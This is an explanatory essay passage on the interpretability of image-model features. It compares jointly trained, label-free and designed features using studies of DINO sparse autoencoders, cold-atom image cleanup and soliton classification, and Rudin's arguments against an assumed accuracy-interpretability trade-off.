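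Linear autoencoders show that features can be arbitrary without depth, nonlinearity or labels. Gradient descent isn't the cause either, because it finds the principal components when the loss favours them. Unlike principal component analysis, the autoencoder's original loss has no rule that singles out individual features. This is a sixth difference, in addition to the five in the table.

Such a rule makes the features reproducible but not necessarily meaningful. If two lamps lit the scene, the recovered brightness feature would still combine their light. Arbitrary axes also contribute less to the problem in a convolutional network, because ReLU removes most of the freedom to re-mix a layer's units.

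### Labels and size without nonlinearity

Depending on labels doesn't by itself make a feature unreadable. A Fisherface, for example, is a linear discriminant that depends on the labels, but anyone can display its weights as an image.

A large number of parameters need not make a model hard to interpret either. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes a linear model that cleans up photographs of cold atoms. Physicists take these photographs by shining a laser through the atoms, and dust in its path adds interference patterns. To remove the patterns, the physicists need to know what the beam would have looked like without the atoms. They build templates from pictures of the beam alone, about 10,000 of them for a very uneven beam. The model finds the mix of templates that best matches the area around the atoms, then uses the same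 mix to fill in the area behind them.

Each template has a weight for every pixel, so the model has many parameters. Spielman and Zwolak still call it highly interpretable, because a template can represent a pattern that changes as a unit, ideally the light scattered by a single speck. This interpretation fails when light from several specks interferes, because the model is linear and the combined pattern is not the sum of the separate ones. The physicists are judging what they themselves can interpret, but their example suggests that the number of parameters matters less for interpretability when every feature is a weighted sum of pixels and the patterns from different sources add together.

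### Networks trained without labels

The DINO networks are deep and nonlinear but learn without labels. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) describes the original training method as self-distillation. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network while the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. DINOv2 added more data and a task of predicting hidden parts of the image. DINOv3 increased the scale again and added a method for producing smoother features.

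Engineers often freeze one of these networks and fit a small classifier to its features. This is a two-stage pipeline, with *g* fixed before *f*, and neither the labels nor the classifier can affect the features. If joint training with a classifier were the main cause of the difficulty, DINO features should be fairly easy to name. (The networks in the studies below are vision transformers, so they also differ from convolutional networks in design.)

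Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries on DINOv2's activations and measured how much three tasks relied on each entry. The 50 entries most important for outlining objects all responded to contours or boundaries. Many of the entries most important for estimating depth responded to perspective lines, to shadows, or to abrupt changes in fine texture. So people can name some of the features, at least in general terms.

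For rabbits, foxes, cats and many other categories, one of the most important entries for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal itself. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the activity in the background disappeared. They call these entries "Elsewhere" concepts, meaning roughly "the rabbit is in this picture, but not here". A map of where such an entry is active would wrongly suggest that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings. The researchers could rule out that explanation only by changing the image.

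Fel and colleagues' dictionary reflects their method as well as what DINOv2 has learned. They used an archetypal autoencoder for its stability, but *Ablating Archetypes* has since called that stability into question. They found that the entries did not fit the usual assumption of many nearly independent directions. Some formed tight clusters, and others came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black. They suggest that a concept may correspond to a region around typical examples instead of a single direction. If so, naming each direction separately would misdescribe how the network organises its information.

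Features are also harder to name at some depths than at others, but greater depth does not always make them harder to name. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that most dictionary entries at layer 24 of a 40-layer DINOv2 responded either to a single category or to many dissimilar ones, while later layers had more entries that responded to a group of related categories.

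### A comparison with label-trained features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood features from networks trained with and without category labels. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and maps of where it was active in each. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar these descriptions were to one another. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

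The networks in the table are similar in size. ViT-B learned from category labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text. All the features came from sparse autoencoders.

| Measure | ViT-B (category labels) | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the feature (50 is chance) | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
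| Participants' confidence (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The only network in the table that learned its features jointly with a classifier, from category labels, had the features that people understood best. If joint training or labels were the main cause of the difficulty, its features should have been harder to understand than the others. People were most confident with DINOv2 features, but those features came last on the other two measures.

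The comparison doesn't prove that labels make features easier to understand, because the networks also differed in their training images and methods. Colin and colleagues chose features that were important for classifying ImageNet photographs, which probably favoured a network trained to sort photographs into categories.

Part of the difference seems to come from how localised the features were. Across six networks, including a smaller label-trained one, features that were active in small regions were easier to locate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The method may account for some of this correlation, because the researchers used the same kind of map to measure locality and to decide which clicks were correct. But locality also had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement between descriptions, which they scored without the maps. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than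 DINOv2 on both tests. These correlations are rough because they come from only six networks.

Automated tests have given less consistent results. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divided each photograph into 16 squares and had a program describe every square. A language model used the descriptions of five photographs that strongly activated a feature to propose a name for it, then used the name to predict the feature's activity in ten other photographs. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so a perfect name would score 1.

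Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of network, image collection and type of sparse autoencoder. DINOv2 scored higher than a label-trained vision transformer in eight of nine matched comparisons, but lower in all nine on another measure based on how similar the images that activate a feature are. Chiaburu and colleagues found no significant agreement between the two measures in general, and warn that the written descriptions lose visual detail. A low score on the first measure may therefore reflect a poor description instead of a meaningless feature.

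These studies disagree about whether label-free features are harder to name than label-trained ones, but both kinds are often hard to name. Fixing the features before fitting the classifier is therefore not enough to make them easy to interpret. However, DINO still involves some joint training, because all of its layers learn from one overall loss. The remaining difficulty could come from depth and nonlinearity, or from not assigning each feature a specific role.

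### Whether a name settles what a variable stands for

Even a feature with a convincing name may not measure what the name suggests. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes some DINOv3 features as "eye-shaped" or "mesh texture", but only as summaries for the reader, without assuming that words and features match one to one. In his 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for similar caution about models whose variables have names from the start.

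Wentworth's example is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs. Either can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth points out that the calculations don't depend on the variables' names, even in a diagram that looks this easy to understand. Replacing every name with a random string wouldn't change the results, and the same mathematics could describe how exercise and room temperature affect sleep.

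For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. A variable called "tree" may not track trees reliably, and checking whether it does is the same problem as checking a neuron. He thinks neural networks have one advantage, because unlabelled neurons make it obvious that nobody knows what they represent, while a familiar name can give false confidence.

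The leaking concept scores support his warning, since a score called "black wing" can also contain information about the beak. Topic models, which learn hidden topics from a collection of documents, also support it. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes how Chang and colleagues tested three such models in 2009, partly by asking people to spot a word that did not belong to a topic. According to *Graph-Sparse LDA* (2014), the models that predicted new text better tended to have topics that people found harder to interpret. *Scalable Models for Computing Hierarchies in Information Networks* (2016) connects this to the larger number of finer topics in the better-fitting models. None of the three was a deep network, so learned variables can be hard to interpret outside deep networks too.

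Several commenters on Wentworth's post thought its title went too far. One argued that a probability model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but that if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. This commenter suggested the more modest claim that logic and probability systems can also be "giant inscrutable messes".

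Other commenters replied that the names in a hand-built model are rarely arbitrary. The value of "season" may come from a calendar, and that of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. An engineer who knows that a tree detector responds to green pixels can predict that it will fail in autumn. The counterargument was that such a detector is not interpretable *as a tree detector*, because it does not reliably track trees. Both points can be true, because knowing what a feature computes is different from knowing what it stands for. Wentworth's argument is about what a feature stands for, so knowing how to calculate the feature is still useful in practice.

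Another objection was that the difficulty comes from learning rather than from neural networks. A person could set every weight of a small network by hand and know what each unit was for. But few people would try this for a network that recognises thousands of objects, and a probability model that did the same job would probably need to learn much of its structure too. Wentworth added that variables in large hand-written programs can also stop meaning what their names suggest, but accepted that the problem is much worse in a learned system of the same size.

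In the most useful reply, a commenter sorted the parts of a system by how they were made. People can build a part from facts they already know, train it for a job they have defined, such as finding the lane boundaries in a photograph of a road, or train it together with the rest of the system to improve the final result, which is called end-to-end training. The commenter expected the first two approaches to let engineers build larger systems before serious problems appeared, though perhaps with worse performance. The commenter later agreed that a *learned* probability model differs from a neural network mostly in degree.

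A contributor to a forum for Stan, a program for building statistical models, says in *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning* that such models can be completely opaque unless their authors try to make them understandable, but that authors can do this and people generally expect them to.

Wentworth's argument shows that the name of a principal component, a concept score or a variable in a diagram is a claim to test, but some of these may still be harder to interpret than others. When people define a part's job, they can check how well it does that job, for example by comparing the lane boundaries it finds with ones a person has marked. A unit in an end-to-end network has no assigned job, so someone must guess what it measures before they can test the guess.

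The concept-model experiments partly support this distinction. In those experiments, giving a feature a defined purpose mattered more than training it separately from the classifier, but neither guaranteed that the feature contained only the information its name suggested.

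## What readable features cost in accuracy

A feature with a defined purpose is easier to check, but engineers abandoned designed features in the 2010s because learned ones were more accurate. The difference in accuracy depends on the task, and many of the best-known comparisons change other things along with the features.

### The 2012 contest

The usual evidence that readable features are much less accurate is AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, where its error rate was almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's. The third team, at 26.98 percent, was close behind the runner-up. *Deep Image* (2015) lists all three among the teams that used only the organisers' training images, so extra data cannot explain the gap.

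Nearly everything else about the entries was different. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the runner-up converted each photograph into Fisher vectors and fitted linear classifiers to them. A Fisher vector records how the small patches of an image differ from a statistical model of typical patches. The third team computed its Fisher vectors from SIFT features and colour statistics. Besides joint training, AlexNet had many nonlinear layers and used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

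The losing systems weren't easy to interpret either. A Fisher vector usually has thousands of entries. HOG features are simpler, but even experts recognised fewer than a quarter of objects from diagrams of them. The ten points are therefore the accuracy lost by using the designed features of 2012, not the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable. Later contests can't show whether better designed features would have narrowed the gap, because most entrants soon switched to convolutional networks.

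### Random, unsupervised and jointly trained filters

In an earlier experiment, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) did isolate the effect of joint training by building one convolutional network and obtaining its filters in several ways. Their results appear in the lecture slides *Neural networks*. The network had two stages followed by a linear classifier. Each stage applied filters and an S-shaped nonlinearity, took absolute values, evened out the local contrast, and pooled the results. They tested the network on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, using 30 training images per category.

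| Source of the filters | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy without the contrast step |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never trained | 62.9% | 33.7% |
| Learned without labels, then frozen | 63.7% | 46.7% |
| Random at first, then trained jointly with the classifier | 64.7% | 59.5% |
| Learned without labels, then trained jointly with the classifier | 65.5% | 60.5% |

Within each column, only the filters differ. Joint training helped most when the designers had left out something useful. In the full network, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, whether the filters started out random or already trained without labels. Without the contrast step, it raised accuracy by 25.8 points when the filters started out random.

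Jarrett and colleagues also tried designed filters. The first stage used Gabor filters, striped patterns that each detect edges at one angle, and the second used templates taken from the first stage's outputs. Accuracy with the designed filters was 55.8 percent, seven points lower than with random filters. The random filters did well partly because the later steps made them selective too. When the researchers synthesised the image that most activated each random filter, it showed faint stripes at a particular angle.

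Thirty images per category is very few, and the result changed with more data. On NORB, a collection of photographs of objects in five categories, random and jointly trained filters had similar error rates when training images were scarce. With 4,860 images per category, the jointly trained network's error rate fell to 5.6 percent, while the error rate with random filters remained high.

At that time, designed features could still give higher accuracy on small collections. According to an NYU web page, a system with SIFT features at the bottom and learned features above them scored over 75 percent on Caltech-101, about ten points higher than the best network in the table. ImageNet, with far more labelled photographs, was a much better test of joint training.

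Principal components have come closer to learned features on handwritten digits. Shen (2021), in *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals*, computed separate components for each digit, about 13 on average. To classify an image, the program squares the image's scores on each digit's components, adds them up, and picks the digit with the largest total. This method classified 93.5 percent of the MNIST test images correctly. Adding transformed copies of the components and an error-correction stage raised accuracy to 96 percent, compared with 98.15 percent for an ordinary network without convolutions.

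Some of these components are easy to name. For the digit eight, Shen describes the first as the average shape and the second as the slant of the handwriting. Shen also concludes that this method explains 96 of the network's 98 points, but that doesn't follow, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The result shows what a readable model can achieve, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

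### Cleaning up photographs of cold atoms

The physicists Spielman and Zwolak compared readable and learned features on two tasks from their field. The first was removing interference patterns from photographs of cold atoms, using templates of the laser beam. They obtained the templates by principal component analysis and had to decide how many to keep.

The error on the training images always falls as the number of components grows, because the later ones reproduce random noise in those images. The physicists therefore divided more than 4,000 images into eight parts, fitted the components to seven, measured the error on the eighth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. The error on the held-out images was lowest with 37 components. A related linear method, which chooses templates specifically to predict the area behind the atoms, did about as well with 24.

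Displayed as a picture, the first component is essentially the average beam. The next shows a diffraction ring and other patterns, and the last few are mostly noise.

The competing network had two paths, a linear one that could match the template method by itself and another that added nonlinear corrections. It used the same images, resolution, error measure and eight-way split as the linear methods. Its error on held-out images was only slightly lower, and the physicists tested more than 100 combinations of settings to achieve that. They set aside no separate images for a final test, so the network's small lead may be partly due to having more settings to adjust.

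Spielman and Zwolak think the linear method is the better choice for everyday laboratory work, where results are needed immediately. They recommend the network for experiments on tiny pixel-by-pixel fluctuations in the atoms, where imaging noise can be larger than the signal.

They also warn that even the leading components may mix several causes, such as changes in the shape of the atom cloud and interference fringes. Such mixing does little harm when removing the total pattern from a photograph, but it matters when identifying which physical property led to a classification. For their second task, they used measurements with a physical meaning instead.

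### An additive model for solitons

A soliton is a wave that keeps its shape as it travels. Physicists can create one in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single wave. A dark soliton appears as a narrow stripe of low density across the cloud, but other disturbances can look almost the same. The task was to sort images with one such stripe into longitudinal solitons (2,229 images), partial solitons that affect only the top half of the cloud (796), and vortices, around which the gas circulates (66).

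A program first fits a curve to the density along the cloud, separately for the top and bottom halves. The curve is a dip with a raised shoulder on each side. The fit gives the depth, width and position of the dip, and the height and imbalance of the shoulders. This reduces each image to 14 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₄.

An additive model gives every class a score of the form

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₄(*x*₁₄)

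where β₀ is a constant and each *f* is a curve learned from the data. In a linear model, every *f* would be a straight line. Spielman and Zwolak used a version called an explainable boosting machine, which can also include a few terms that depend on two features at once. Training goes through the features many times. At each step, it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using a single feature, and adds the tree's output to that feature's curve. Over many steps, the curve can develop bends and sharp jumps.

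To read the model, an analyst plots each feature's contribution to the score against the feature's value. Suppose the model is deciding whether an image shows a partial soliton, and β₀ is −0.5. For this image, depth in the top half contributes 2, depth in the bottom half contributes −1, and the other features contribute nothing. The score is therefore 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 62 percent. The analyst can see that the deep dip at the top was the main reason for the result, and can read from its curve how a shallower dip would have changed the score. Apart from the two-feature terms, a given change in one measurement changes the score by the same amount whatever the other measurements are, which isn't true of a unit deep in a convolutional network.

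In the trained model, a deeper dip in the top half counts towards a partial soliton and against a longitudinal one. A deeper dip in the bottom half has the opposite effect. These effects make sense because the physicists had flipped some images so that every partial soliton was at the top. The curve for the dip's position in the bottom half is almost flat, as it should be if the type of soliton depends on its shape rather than its location.

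The table compares the additive model with two convolutional networks that took the pixels as input. Balanced accuracy is the percentage correct in each class, averaged over the three classes, so the few vortices count as much as the many longitudinal solitons.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Vortices found |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 92.2% | 85% |
| Additive model, with extra vortex images | 94.3% | 93% |
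| Simple convolutional network (average of ten runs) | 78.3% | 62% |
| Convolutional network designed for solitons (best run) | 87.0% | 85% |

The extra images were copies of real vortices, altered in ways that preserved the vortices' physical symmetries. Spielman and Zwolak conclude that the supposed trade-off between performance and explainability need not hold in every setting.

The comparison gives the additive model an advantage, though. An earlier program had assigned the class labels using the same kind of fitted curve that supplies the additive model's features. The additive model therefore had to approximate a rule from the numbers behind it, while the networks had to learn to extract equivalent numbers from the pixels. Using labels from an independent physical measurement would make the comparison fairer.

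The networks were also at a disadvantage because the physicists had not tuned their settings. The published account describes adding vortex images only for the additive model, so it is unclear whether the networks also trained on them. The first test of the additive model included only 13 vortices, so identifying one more would have raised its balanced accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the apparent gain from the extra images.

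An earlier study from Zwolak's group, *Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data* (Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues, 2023), also compared additive models with networks on the same images but got a very different ranking. Its best network first learned to reproduce the images and then trained on the labels.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Vortices found | Balanced accuracy |
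|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, fitted parameters only | 87.4% | 1.8% | 56.3% |
| Additive, fitted parameters and designed image features | 92.8% | 44.5% | 75.2% |
| Best convolutional network | 91.9% | 96.6% | 91.8% |

By ordinary accuracy, the better additive model narrowly beat the network. By balanced accuracy, the network was more than 16 points ahead, because it found nearly all the vortices. It also raised more false alarms, as over a third of the images it called vortices were something else. Its balanced accuracy is close to the additive model's 92.2 percent in the 2026 study, so a well-chosen network might have removed most of the gap there. (The two studies divided the images differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

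The designed features in the second row show how reading a model can help improve it. Schug and colleagues used a Gabor filter to locate the disturbance and measured the filter's response in each quarter of the surrounding region. A plot from the additive model showed that the contrast between quarters mattered for vortices, so they added features that compare neighbouring quarters. Adding these features and the fitted parameters raised the share of vortices found from 31.8 to 44.5 percent.

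### Rudin's case against assuming a trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Comparisons usually run several algorithms on one fixed dataset, but in practice an analyst looks at the results, corrects the data and tries again. A readable model makes mistakes in the data easier to find. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and reprocessing the data helped much more.

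Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, such as medical or financial records, where each feature already has a meaning. In a 2018 contest to predict whether borrowers would default, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, with three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison is weak evidence about learned features.

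Rudin offers a general reason to expect that some accurate models are also readable. When data is limited, many models are often almost equally accurate, and statisticians call this group a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. Even if such a model exists, finding it can be computationally hard, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what counts as understandable.

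The argument is weaker for photographs, because nobody knows a short list of measurements that can distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects accuracy when the inputs are pixels or sound, and that using only a few pixels makes no sense. Spielman and Zwolak point out that an additive model's explanations are only as meaningful as the features it receives. Their own features were useful because physicists already knew what a soliton looks like.

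For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those in training pictures of that species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from. The prototypes are part of the calculation, which is an advantage over explanations produced afterwards. But the network still measures similarity with jointly learned features, so two patches can be close for reasons a person wouldn't guess, as happened when a patch of water resembled a car in HOG features.

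*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an additive model performed slightly worse than a black box, with an AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.917. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts little or no gap where the relationships in the data are simple or well understood, and a larger one for high-dimensional data with complex patterns. Results from concept bottleneck models are broadly consistent with this prediction. These models lost some accuracy on birds but none on knee X-rays, where radiologists already had a short list of signs to look for.

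*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that building an interpretable model as accurate as a black box takes a lot of specialist knowledge, so interpretability requires more effort even when accuracy is equal. It also cites particle physicists who expect a general trade-off between performance and interpretability in neural networks.

The dispute is hard to settle because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no agreed measure. *Improving Explanations* (2026) mentions the lack of an objective measure as part of the disagreement. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counts the nonzero weights in linear models and the nodes in decision trees, and avoids comparing interpretability across different kinds of model. Neither count would help much with an eigenface, which may have thousands of nonzero weights and still be easier to inspect than a deep unit.

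### Choosing between the designs

Designed features are better when experts can already say which measurements determine the answer, especially if labelled images are scarce. They are also worth some loss of accuracy when a person has to justify individual decisions, or when the model is meant to teach its users about the subject. Principal components suit a narrower set of tasks, such as removing a laser's interference pattern, in which most of the relevant variation is linear and nobody needs each component to have a separate cause.

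Joint training is the better choice when nobody can list the useful features and plenty of labelled images resemble those in deployment. It makes most sense where people can check the network's answers without understanding its features, for example by comparing a sample of the answers with the correct labels. If the images in deployment differ from the training data, the network's lead over hand-chosen features may be smaller than it was on the original test images, or may disappear.

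An engineer can also combine a readable model with a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrids that use the readable model for simple inputs and pass the others to the black box. Suppose the readable model is 97 percent accurate on the easiest 80 percent of images and 70 percent accurate on the rest, where a network would be 85 percent accurate. The readable model alone would be 91.6 percent accurate overall, and passing the difficult images to the network would raise that to 94.6 percent. The drawback is that people get no explanation for the difficult images, where they may want one most.

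The loss in accuracy is rarely obvious in advance, so it makes sense to build a readable model carefully and compare its accuracy with the network's. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box for important decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For images, the comparison should use labels that don't come from either model's features and an accuracy measure that gives enough weight to rare but important cases.
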